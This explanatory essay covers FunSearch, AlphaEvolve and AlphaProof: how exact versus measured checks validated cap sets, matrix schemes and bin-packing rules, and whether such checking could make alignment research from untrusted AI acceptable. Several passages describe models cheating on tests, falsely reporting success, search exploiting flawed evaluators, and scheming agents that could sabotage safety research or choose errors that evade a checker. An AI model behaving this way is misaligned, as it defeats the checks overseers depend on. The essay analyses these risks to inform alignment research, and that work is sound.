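# FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof: machine discoveries accepted through automatic checking, and what they show for alignment research

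## What automatic checking is and what it is claimed to replace

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof are AI systems that Google DeepMind announced between December 2023 and May 2025. Each pairs a language model, which proposes answers to a mathematical or engineering problem, with a checker, an automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores each proposal. Mathematicians and engineers adopted the results, some of which concerned problems that had been open for decades, because the proposals had passed the check. They gave little weight to the model's reliability. AI safety researchers have since asked whether the same arrangement would let them use research from AI systems they have no good reason to trust.

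### Language models and their errors

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. To train it, developers take a very large body of writing and adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) that AlphaProof's network went through this stage on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. Other kinds of training usually follow, but this first stage explains why the output reads well and may still be wrong. It favours text that resembles what people write, without checking whether the text is true, so a model can produce a false proof that reads much like a true one.

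Language models can produce plausible but incorrect statements, which researchers call confabulations or hallucinations. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe these errors as the main obstacle to using language models for scientific discovery. More capable models still have this problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, collect examples, including convincing false proofs and exaggerated reports of unfinished work. On coding tasks with no solution, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

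### What a check can establish

Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe many mathematical problems as "easy to evaluate" although "hard to solve". Sudoku is a small example. A difficult puzzle can take an hour to solve, but a completed grid takes only a minute or two to check. The checker confirms that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are unchanged. The result doesn't depend on whether the person who filled in the grid reasoned, guessed or copied the answer.

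The number of correct rows, columns and boxes in a Sudoku grid is an *exact score*, meaning a score that settles a claim without sampling or judgement. A grid that scores 27 out of 27 with its original clues unchanged is a solution, regardless of what anyone later learns about its author.

Suppose someone instead offers a computer program and claims that it solves sudokus. The natural test is to run it on a hundred puzzles. If it solves 97, that figure is a *measured score*, meaning an estimate from test cases, simulations or trials that may come out differently on other cases. Each of the 97 grids passed an exact check, but the claim about the program rests on a sample, and the next hundred puzzles may be harder or of a type the programmer never considered.

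A school that wants to know how well its pupils reason might count the sudokus they finish. The count is a *proxy*, a quantity that people measure in place of the property they care about. Even an accurate count can mislead, because pupils can raise it by practising sudoku or by copying.

*False acceptance* occurs when a checker passes a candidate that does not have the property claimed for it. For example, a programmer might write a sudoku checker that tests the rows and columns but forget to make it test the boxes. The checker would then pass a grid whose top row is 1 to 9 and whose other rows each repeat the row above with its first digit moved to the end. Every row and column in this grid contains each digit once, but the top left box contains the digit 3 three times.

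### The three systems

FunSearch, which appeared in December 2023, writes short programs that construct mathematical objects or make a repeated decision well. A program called an evaluator checks each candidate by giving it a score. The announcement, *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), presents the evaluator as the safeguard against hallucinations. FunSearch was applied to the cap set problem, which asks for the largest collection of points in a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. It found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known, and the score for this problem is exact. It was also applied to bin packing, where a rule must assign each arriving item to a container. The evaluator counted the containers that a rule used on test instances, so those scores measure the rule's performance on those instances.

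AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025 and extends the approach from one short function to whole files of code. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), its results include a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The checker is again an evaluator that the user has to supply, and its scores are exact for some tasks and based on measurement for others. In the technical white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write that the human defines "What?" and the system works out "How?" They leave out tasks that need experiments by hand, because the method depends on automatic scoring.

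A user can also write a faulty evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Some conditions, such as a function being positive everywhere, apply to infinitely many points, but an evaluator may test only finitely many. The search sometimes found candidates that passed at the tested points but broke the condition elsewhere, which is a false acceptance like that of the sudoku with the bad boxes.

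AlphaProof, which dates from July 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a proof assistant in which people express statements and proofs as code and a machine checks every step. Lean's kernel, the small core of the software, decides whether a proof is valid. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The organisers already have solutions to Olympiad problems, so these proofs added no new theorem to mathematics. They are as relevant to the question of trust as proofs of new theorems would be, because the kernel doesn't use a known solution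 to check a proof.

A checker mostly replaces expert reading. Without one, a mathematician who receives a long proof from an unfamiliar source must either rely on the author's record or go through the argument line by line. Georgiev and colleagues used both kinds of checking in one project. They looked for small sets in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found constructions, and another Google system, Deep Think, wrote proofs about their size. In three dimensions, AlphaProof turned such a proof into Lean code, which gave the mathematicians the certainty they wanted. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the mathematicians went back to checking by hand.

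### Alignment research and the regress

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them, and on finding out whether they do. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 report by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, studies ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, prompt injection and power seeking. Sycophancy is giving way to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. In prompt injection, a model follows an instruction that someone has hidden in the data it processes. Power seeking is taking covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage the model doesn't need.

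Few people do alignment research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), leading models already help develop their successors, which raises the question of how alignment research can keep up. One answer is to have AI systems do alignment research too.

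This answer leads to a regress, because it seems that the AI must be aligned before it can help with alignment. A developer needs alignment research because it does not yet know whether it can trust its AI systems. If one of those systems does the research, the findings are of little use unless the system reported them honestly, and the developer needs that same research to establish whether it did.

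Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe the plan in a way that makes the dependence visible. They number successive AI agents from 0 upwards. Agent N works with human researchers to gather evidence about Agent N+1, and the programme turns this into an overall safety assessment, a combined judgement, from all the evidence, of how likely the new model is to be safe. They write the quantity as

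P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

where an agent schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then joins the work on Agent N+2. The hope is that small steps in capability keep each assessment within the reach of the agent that helps to make it. But Agent 0 must not be scheming, and no earlier agent can supply the evidence for that. If people misjudge Agent 0, it could sabotage the research on Agent 1, and the fault would pass to every assessment after it.

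A developer might try to break the regress by testing the producer. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants within an AI laboratory, and confirmed no instances. This is useful evidence, but as a measurement it covers only the situations the testers tried, and a model with a hidden objective would have a motive to behave well whenever it recognised a test.

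The other option is automatic checking, in which the developer tests the product without judging the producer's character. A completed sudoku, for example, is correct if each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9, even if a cheat filled it in. Chen and colleagues had AI agents devise training methods to reduce alignment failures, and scored the results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

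Moving from mathematics to alignment does change the kind of producer, though. DeepMind's evaluators had to filter out confabulations, which are errors without a purpose, whereas a scheming agent would choose its errors. This makes no difference if the checker is complete and exact, because a wrong Sudoku grid fails whatever the reason for the error. It matters a great deal if the checker doesn't test the boxes. Someone who fills in digits at random will almost never produce a grid with perfect rows and columns, but someone who knows about the missing test needs only a minute to write a wrong grid that passes. A search that keeps whatever scores highest can also find such a gap without any bad intent, as the experience of Georgiev and colleagues shows.

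### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for carrying the method over to alignment has four numbered premises, the last of which is also its conclusion.

1. Mathematicians and engineers accepted the results of FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof without trusting the models that produced them.
2. Identifiable conditions made this acceptance possible.
3. Important alignment research meets those conditions.
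4. People can therefore accept such research from an AI that they do not trust.

The sections that follow test each premise, because the argument could fail at any of them.

Accepting results "without trusting the models" shifts part of the trust to the people who defined what counted as success. People wrote each evaluator. At the Olympiad, human experts translated the problems into Lean before AlphaProof began, and a translation error could have led the kernel to certify a proof of a different statement.

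Premise 4 follows only if the conditions are *sufficient* for acceptance, so premise 2 has to be stronger than its wording suggests. The three successes show at most that the conditions were present. It is also easy to pick the wrong conditions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best with an efficient evaluator, a score that registers partial improvement, and a program outline with one part left open for the search to fill. A score that registers partial improvement helps a search find something, but it adds no reason to believe the result. Lean only accepts or rejects a finished proof, with no partial score, and it is the firmest check that any of the three systems used.

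Most of the disagreement concerns premise 3. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on the standing of scientific claims produced with AI's help, grants that a reliable evaluator gives strong grounds for accepting a result, but notes that clinical medicine, ecology and social science often lack evaluators that are cheap, clear and low in noise. Bowkis and colleagues think much of alignment research is in the same position. They distinguish *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria of success on which experts agree, from *fuzzy* tasks, which lack them. Because developers cannot safely test an advanced model in situations where it could do serious harm, researchers study proxies, such as tests of honesty, and somebody has to judge how well a good score on the proxy predicts the model's conduct elsewhere. That judgement is a fuzzy task, and Bowkis and colleagues think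 people are systematically bad at it.

Wen and colleagues supply the best evidence on the other side. They gave AI agents the open alignment problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it, and the agents outperformed human researchers. They call the problem *outcome-gradable*, meaning that researchers can score success from the result alone. They add that most alignment research today is not outcome-gradable, and Anthropic, describing the same work, says that the team chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. In a later announcement, Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Both camps agree that some alignment problems can be scored automatically, but they disagree about how much of the important work those problems make up and how closely a score on a benchmark resembles a score on a cap set.

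Premise 4 has a separate difficulty, even if premise 3 holds. A developer who decides to deploy a model relies on many findings at once, whereas a mathematician can accept a single cap set by itself. Bowkis and colleagues argue that findings can each be correct, up to their stated uncertainty, and still produce a badly wrong overall safety assessment if the uncertainties are correlated and nobody has modelled the correlation properly.

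## FunSearch and the exact scoring of a mathematical object

FunSearch's 512-point cap set has an exact score, and its bin-packing rules have measured ones. The two results have fared differently since 2023.

### Cap sets

The cap set problem concerns points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. There are nine such points in two dimensions and 3^n in n dimensions. Arithmetic on the coordinates is modulo 3, so counting goes 0, 1, 2 and then back to 0. Three different points form a line exactly when their coordinates add up to 0 modulo 3 in every position. A line can therefore leave the grid on one side and re-enter on the opposite side. A *cap set* is a set of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one in each dimension.

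Any two points determine the third point on their line. If the two are x and y, the third is

z = −(x + y) mod 3,

worked out separately in each coordinate. For example, (0,1) and (1,0) add up to (1,1), so the third point is (2,2), because 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 counts as 0.

Checking a set means taking every pair of its points, working out the third point and looking for it in the set. The four points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) make six pairs.

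| Pair | Sum | Third point | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,2) | No |
| (0,0) and (1,0) | (1,0) | (2,0) | No |
| (0,0) and (1,1) | (1,1) | (2,2) | No |
| (0,1) and (1,0) | (1,1) | (2,2) | No |
| (0,1) and (1,1) | (1,2) | (2,1) | No |
| (1,0) and (1,1) | (2,1) | (1,2) | No |

The set is therefore a cap set of size 4. No fifth point can be added, because each of the other five points in the grid appears in the table as a third point.

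The table does not rule out a quite different cap set with five points, but a short proof does. Suppose there were one. Each of the three rows holds at most two of its points, since three would be a line, so the rows must hold two, two and one. Let P be the point that is alone in its row. Four lines pass through P, and together they cover the whole grid. One of them is P's own row, which holds no other point of the set, so the other four points lie on the remaining three lines. One of those lines must therefore hold two of them, which form a complete line with P, and a cap set cannot contain a complete line.

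A set that passes the check gives a lower bound on the largest possible size. Proving an upper bound requires an argument about every possible set. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension six, and in dimension six it is 112. FunSearch looks for examples, so it can raise lower bounds but cannot show that a set is the largest.

### What people write and what the model may change

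Before a run, a person writes an evaluator, a program skeleton, and a starting version of the one function that the language model may rewrite. For cap sets, this function is called `priority`. It takes a point and returns a number that determines how early the skeleton tries to add that point.

The skeleton computes the priority of every point once, at the start. It then adds the available point with the highest priority to the set, rules out the third point on every line through that point and one already in the set, and repeats until no points are left. The evaluator returns the number of points in the finished set.

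The starting version of `priority` returns 0 for every point, and the skeleton breaks ties by taking points in numerical order. In two dimensions it takes (0,0) and (0,1), which rules out (0,2). It then takes (1,0) and (1,1), leaving no other point it can add, so the result is the four-point set in the table. In eight dimensions the same starting function gives the 2^8 = 256 points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and the search had to improve on that size.

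### The search loop

The language model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 for writing code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did not train it further on the problems. They describe a cycle that FunSearch repeats about a million times:

1. FunSearch picks one of ten separate populations of programs, which the researchers call islands, and draws two programs from it.
2. It places the two in a prompt in order of score, under the names `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, and adds the heading of an empty function, `priority_v2`.
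3. The model writes the body of the empty function. It does this four times for each prompt.
4. FunSearch runs each new function inside the skeleton. It discards any that crash, give invalid output or exceed the limits, which for cap sets were 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory.
5. The evaluator scores the rest, and FunSearch adds them to the island that supplied the prompt.

The draw in step 1 favours high scores. FunSearch groups an island's programs into clusters that have the same scores on every input, and chooses cluster i, with score s_i, with probability

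P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T).

The temperature T starts at 0.1, falls towards zero as the island fills up, and returns to 0.1 after every 30,000 programs. Even at 0.1, a cluster that scores 1 higher than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. Within a cluster, FunSearch is more likely to pick shorter programs.

Selection this steep can fill a population with variants of one idea. To prevent that, FunSearch evolves programs on separate islands. Every four hours, it empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

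A mistake in this machinery would make the search slower or less successful. It could not make a set that contains a line pass as a cap set, because the skeleton runs every function the same way, regardless of its source.

### Why FunSearch looks for programs

FunSearch searches for a priority function instead of searching directly for the 512 points. *X-evolve* (2025), which describes a later system of the same kind, gives the number of ways to choose 512 points from the eight-dimensional grid as about 10^779. A priority function is only a few lines long, and because it applies one rule to every point, the sets it leads to tend to have a pattern. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think this is why the method works, since most problems that people care about have structure and a short program can describe a large structured object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the same explanation for the cap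 set result. The drawback is that a large set with no pattern would be very hard to find with this method.

People can also read a program, and in the supplement to their paper, Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe doing this for the 512-point set. The first 128 points that the skeleton added were exactly half of all the points without zeros. They could tell which half from the code, which compared coordinates in mirrored positions. The set contained the points where at least two of these comparisons matched. With more work of this kind, they wrote out an explicit construction that needs no search.

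Such a program has limits as an explanation. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), a mathematics paper that used FunSearch on other problems, reports that programs evolved for one instance of a problem tend to do poorly on further instances.

### The record set in eight dimensions

The earlier record in eight dimensions was 496 points, according to *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024). FunSearch found 512. The full check is the one in the table above, with more rows. A set of 512 points has

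512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816

pairs. For each pair, a program adds the eight coordinates, works out the third point and tests whether it is in the set. If a single third point is there, the claim is false. If none is, the set is a cap set, and the largest cap set in eight dimensions has at least 512 points. An ordinary computer gets through the whole list almost at once.

The supplement's code shows that FunSearch's evaluator only counts points. The skeleton does the testing by computing a third point for each new point and every earlier one. Adding the second point takes one such computation, the third takes two, and the 512th takes 511, for a total of 130,816, one for each pair. The model's function therefore decides only the order in which the skeleton tries points, and a poor order gives a small but valid cap set.

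This relies on the skeleton being written without mistakes, but anyone who doubts it can check the finished list of points with a few lines of new code. Holden (2026), in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, reached the same set by another route. Holden built a cap set from older, well-known ones, proved that the construction works, and compared the result with FunSearch's published rule on all 6,561 points of the grid. The two sets were identical after a change of coordinates.

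Only four of Romera-Paredes and colleagues' 140 runs (under 3%) found a set of size 512. A mathematician who was right that rarely would have trouble getting others to read a proof, but the other 136 runs don't affect this result because the check applies only to the set itself.

The check does not establish everything that people say about the set. Calling it a record depends on knowing the earlier figure. Whether it is interesting is for mathematicians to judge, and part of the answer is that it turned out to be closely related to the Hill cap, the 112-point set that is the largest possible in six dimensions. Holden still lists 512 as the best known size in eight dimensions, but nobody has proved that it is the maximum.

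### A bound for all dimensions

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows as the dimension increases. If c_n is the largest size in n dimensions, the growth rate, or capacity, is

C = sup c_n^(1/n),

the least number that c_n^(1/n) never exceeds. Any single cap set gives a lower bound on C, because placing the coordinates of its points side by side produces cap sets in higher dimensions: m points in n dimensions give m² points in 2n dimensions, and so on. The 512-point set gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.181. This was no advance, since the bound already stood at 2.2180.

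That earlier bound came from *admissible sets*, which describe how to combine small cap sets into very large ones. An admissible set here is a list of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2. Every vector has the same number of non-zero entries, and no two vectors have their non-zero entries in exactly the same positions. Any three of the vectors also have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 0 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2. A computer can check these conditions exactly, as it can for cap sets.

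FunSearch first found an admissible set of 792 vectors with 12 entries each, which raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program and noticed that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. Rotating the entries within any group left the whole set unchanged. They rewrote the skeleton to build only sets with this symmetry, which made the search space much smaller. FunSearch then found a set of 237,984 vectors with 24 entries each, which raised the bound to 2.2202. The best upper bound was 2.756, so most of the gap remained.

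The evaluator confirmed only the size of each admissible set. A theorem about how cap sets combine, which mathematicians had proved years earlier, connects that size to C. Without the theorem, an exact score on an object could not have supported a claim about infinitely many dimensions.

Others have since improved the bound. *X-evolve* reached 2.2203, and Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, proved that C is greater than 2.2292. Lu's proof uses FunSearch's 512-point set as one of its building blocks. Holden's new record set, with 1,104 points in nine dimensions, also contains two copies of it, up to a change of coordinates. Lu and Holden could use FunSearch's set without considering whether Codey was a reliable model.

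### Which parts of the system mattered

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of it and running each version five times. The target was a symmetric admissible set of 3,003 vectors. The complete system succeeded in two runs, and a version that put one earlier program in the prompt instead of two succeeded in one. The versions without the skeleton, without evolution, or with a single island never succeeded.

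They also tried other sources of new programs. StarCoder, a smaller open model, missed the target but still found sets large enough to beat the earlier bound on C. Random edits to the code did much worse, and no run came within 240 vectors of the target, even after more than 50 million programs. So the language model made a real difference to the search, though the choice of model seems to matter less. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* reports spending about $10 on model calls and seeing no gain from larger models.

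### Bin packing

In online bin packing, each item must go into a container before the next one arrives, and the aim is to use few containers. A common rule, *best fit*, puts the item in the fullest container that still has room for it. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that gives each container a priority.

The evaluator ran each candidate on a set of generated lists and averaged the results. For one family of problems, it used 20 lists of 120 items. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then tested the best rule on standard benchmark lists that the search had not used. On the shortest lists, the new rule used 5.30% more containers than the theoretical minimum, compared with 5.81% for best fit. On the longest, it used 2.47% more, compared with 4.94%. A separate rule, for sizes that follow a Weibull distribution (a curve that resembles many real scheduling workloads), used 0.03%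 more than the minimum on lists of 100,000 items, compared with 3.79% for best fit.

These measurements are careful, but they do not establish how the rules perform on other lists, as a list of two items shows. In the first family, containers hold 150 units and items range from 20 to 100. Suppose an item of 80 arrives, followed by one of 55. Best fit puts both in one container and leaves 15 units empty. FunSearch's rule gives the partly filled container a priority of 0.97 and an empty one 0.99, so it opens a second container. This makes sense when many more items are coming, because no item is small enough to fill a gap of 15. If the list ends there, the rule has used two containers when one was enough.

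Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, also found that the rule does worse than best fit, on average, with fewer than 90 items. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tried the rules on 6,064 lists from 12 collections. The Weibull rule performed as well as the original paper reported on lists like those it had evolved on, but it came last in all 12 collections, with an average excess of 113.21% against 5.85% for best fit. The rule for the first family held up much better, ranking second overall behind best fit, and nothing in the original scores had indicated this difference.

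Herrmann and Pallez also dispute that the bin-packing rules were a discovery. They designed a simpler rule, with two adjustable numbers, that does better than FunSearch's, and they could find no earlier work on these particular distributions of item sizes. So FunSearch had beaten general-purpose rules on a problem that nobody seems to have tried to solve. By June 2026 the FunSearch paper had 1,498 citations, but Herrmann and Pallez had found no work that builds on its bin-packing rules. The cap set has been more useful since, and I don't think that is only luck, because people could build on it without asking where else it would hold.

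### Davis's criticism

Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, made the most detailed early criticism in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*. Davis accepts the mathematical results but argues that people supplied most of what mattered, including the skeleton, the evaluator and the starting function. The model repeatedly received two short functions and had to produce another like them, without being told what they were for. Davis points out that a superhuman mathematician in the model's place would have had no opportunity to use its abilities. Davis gives Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team and an expert on cap sets, "99.99% of the credit" for the symmetry that led to the bound of 2.2202.

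Romera-Paredes and colleagues say much of this themselves. They write that the model probably uses little context about the problem, and they call it a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". Davis slightly overstates one point. In the published code, the one-line description of `priority` mentions the cap set, so those words probably did reach the model. The test with random edits also shows that the model contributed something that was hard to replace. But Davis is right about the division of labour. People did not need to trust the model because they had written the parts that guaranteed a valid answer and left the model only a choice of order.

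Davis also objects to the publicity. *Technology Review* wrongly reported that Google DeepMind had cracked a famous unsolved problem; the size of the largest cap set in eight dimensions is still unknown, and so is C. In the company's announcement, Fawzi and Romera Paredes wrote of addressing "society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges". Davis saw essentially no reason to expect that, and thought FunSearch among the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics. This was too pessimistic, since FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, has produced results in both mathematics and engineering.

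Another complaint is that the paper does not say which other problems the team tried, so the published successes may be a favourable selection. This does not affect the cap set result, because 512 points with no three in a line are a cap set however many other attempts failed. But it matters a good deal for the claim that the method works on many kinds of problem, because that claim depends on a success rate, which FunSearch's evaluators did not measure.

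## AlphaEvolve and the difference between exact and measured scores

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's basic loop but can edit much larger programs and use evaluations that take much longer to run, so Google DeepMind could apply it to working computer systems as well as mathematics. The 2025 white paper therefore reports both formulas that anyone can verify with algebra and percentages that Google measured in its own data centres.

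### What changed from FunSearch

FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines across a whole file, in any programming language. AlphaEvolve combined two general-purpose models, using Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. Novikov and colleagues found that stronger models gave better results, which was not the case with FunSearch.

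AlphaEvolve needs thousands of candidates per search, where FunSearch needed millions, so it can take longer to evaluate each one. FunSearch required an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing time on a single candidate, split across many machines.

Davis had objected that FunSearch's model received almost no information about the problem. AlphaEvolve's prompts can include a description of the problem, equations, research papers, and the scores and output of earlier programs. In tests on two problems, the results got worse when Novikov and colleagues removed this context, and also when each prompt started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes.

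An AlphaEvolve evaluator can return several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that this often helps even when people care about only one. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work in different ways, so the model has more varied examples to learn from.

Some qualities, such as the simplicity of a program, are hard to define in code. AlphaEvolve lets the user have a separate language model grade programs on these qualities, and either add the grade to the other scores or discard programs that fail. These grades are only as reliable as the model that gives them, so the user still has to trust a model's judgment.

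### One cycle of the search

Before a run, the user writes a starting program and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The program has to run, but its functions can be trivial. The user also writes a function called `evaluate`, which returns one or more numbers, with higher numbers being better. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following steps, with many cycles running at the same time:

1. It draws a parent program from its database, along with other programs to serve as inspiration.
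2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background that the user supplied.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent program and gives new code to replace it.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, which produces a child program.
5. The evaluators run the child on small or easy tests first. If it does well enough, they move on to harder ones.
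6. AlphaEvolve stores the child in the database with its scores and output. The database favours programs that score well but also keeps a variety of approaches.

Novikov and colleagues call the sequence of tests in step 5 an evaluation cascade. It saves computing time but may reject a good program early. It doesn't make false acceptance more likely, because a program that passes the early tests still has to pass the last one.

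For many mathematical problems, the evolved program is a search method. It receives the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. The program's score is the score of the best construction it finds. These programs can be hard to understand, but the check applies only to the constructions they produce.

### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that 2 × 2 matrices need seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49.

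Saving one multiplication in 49 matters mainly because the scheme also works when the entries are large matrices. If it is applied recursively, the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows like n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's method. Theorists had already reached lower exponents by other means.

In schemes of this type, each multiplication takes a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix and multiplies it by a weighted sum of entries from the second. Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of the results. In Strassen's scheme, for example, two of the seven products are

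M₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and M₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂,

and the top right entry of the answer is M₃ + M₅. Expanding the brackets gives

a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂,

which is the correct entry. The unwanted terms cancel whatever numbers the letters stand for, so this one calculation covers every possible pair of matrices.

The check on AlphaEvolve's scheme is the same calculation on a larger scale. Let u_r(i) be the weight of entry i of the first matrix in multiplication r, v_r(j) the weight of entry j of the second matrix, and w_r(k) the weight of multiplication r in entry k of the answer. The scheme is correct if

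Σ u_r(i) v_r(j) w_r(k) = T(i, j, k), summing over r = 1 to 48,

where T(i, j, k) is 1 if the product of entries i and j belongs in entry k of the answer, and 0 if it does not. Each of i, j and k runs over 16 entries, so there are 16³ = 4,096 equations to check. In 64 of them the right-hand side is 1.

A program evolved by AlphaEvolve found the 2,304 weights in this scheme; Gemini did not write them directly. Novikov and colleagues began with a standard program that starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to bring the two sides of the equations closer together. In 15 rounds of edits, AlphaEvolve added random noise, a penalty for large weights, and a term that pulls weights towards whole numbers and halves, among other changes.

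A numerical search like this might finish with weights such as 0.4998 and −1.0003, which make the equations almost true. That doesn't establish an exact scheme, because for some sizes of matrix, approximate schemes can get arbitrarily close while using fewer multiplications than any exact scheme can. The evaluator therefore rounds each weight to the nearest whole number or half and tests the rounded scheme. The scheme is exact if every equation holds and fails otherwise, however small the error was before rounding. Computers store whole numbers and halves exactly, so the test adds no error.

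The evolved program also had a measured score. Novikov and colleagues ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. As with the cap sets, the success rate does not affect the result.

AlphaEvolve was tried on 54 combinations of matrix sizes. It beat the best known number of multiplications in 14, matched it in 38 and fell short in two.

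### Numerical answers that do not round

Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of these problems involve positions or lengths that are not whole numbers or halves, so rounding can't make an approximate answer exact.

One of them is the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593. Georgiev and colleagues describe an evaluator that checks every pair of outer spheres of radius 1. If the distance d between their centres is less than 2, the spheres overlap and the evaluator adds a penalty of 2 − d. A total of zero would mean a valid arrangement, but limited computer precision usually leaves a small remainder. When the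 total is below about 10⁻²⁰, a simple mathematical argument shows that an exact arrangement exists nearby, so the result depends on that argument as well as on the score.

There was no such argument for spherical designs. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere over which any polynomial, up to a chosen degree, has the same average as over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a set when its error was below 10⁻⁸, and found several sizes that would improve on published ones if exact designs exist near these sets. They describe the sets as high-precision candidates and leave that proof to future work.

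AlphaEvolve's result on a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem has both an estimated score and a guaranteed one. The problem asks for the largest object that can get round two bends in a corridor. AlphaEvolve proposed a sequence of movements, and the evaluator worked out how large an object could follow it. The best object's volume is estimated at 1.84, but a careful count of the cells that stayed inside the corridor throughout guarantees only 1.81, which is the figure other mathematicians can build on.

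### Data centres, kernels and chips

The white paper's engineering results concern speed and efficiency, which Google had to measure. For some tasks, it also needed to know that the changed code still gave correct answers.

| Task | Score during the search | Further checks | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs in data centres | Simulation of past workloads | Recent workloads kept out of the search, then measurements in use | 0.7% of computing resources recovered |
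| Matrix multiplication for training Gemini | Running time on Google's own AI chips (TPUs) | Matrix sizes kept out of the search | 23% faster on average, with 1% less total training time |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Area and power use | Verification of the circuit and review by its designers | Unnecessary bits removed, with no percentage given |
| FlashAttention, a core step in running language models | Running time, with outputs compared on random inputs | Human experts confirmed correctness for all inputs | 32% faster, and 15% for the code around it |

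The scheduling task resembles bin packing with two kinds of space, processor time and memory. A machine that runs out of memory may have idle processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve's rule gives each machine a score of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. If a job would take half of each, the score is −3. If it would take half of the processor capacity but only a tenth of the memory, the score is −5.8. The rule prefers the first machine, where the job uses up both resources at the same rate and is less likely to leave one of them stranded.

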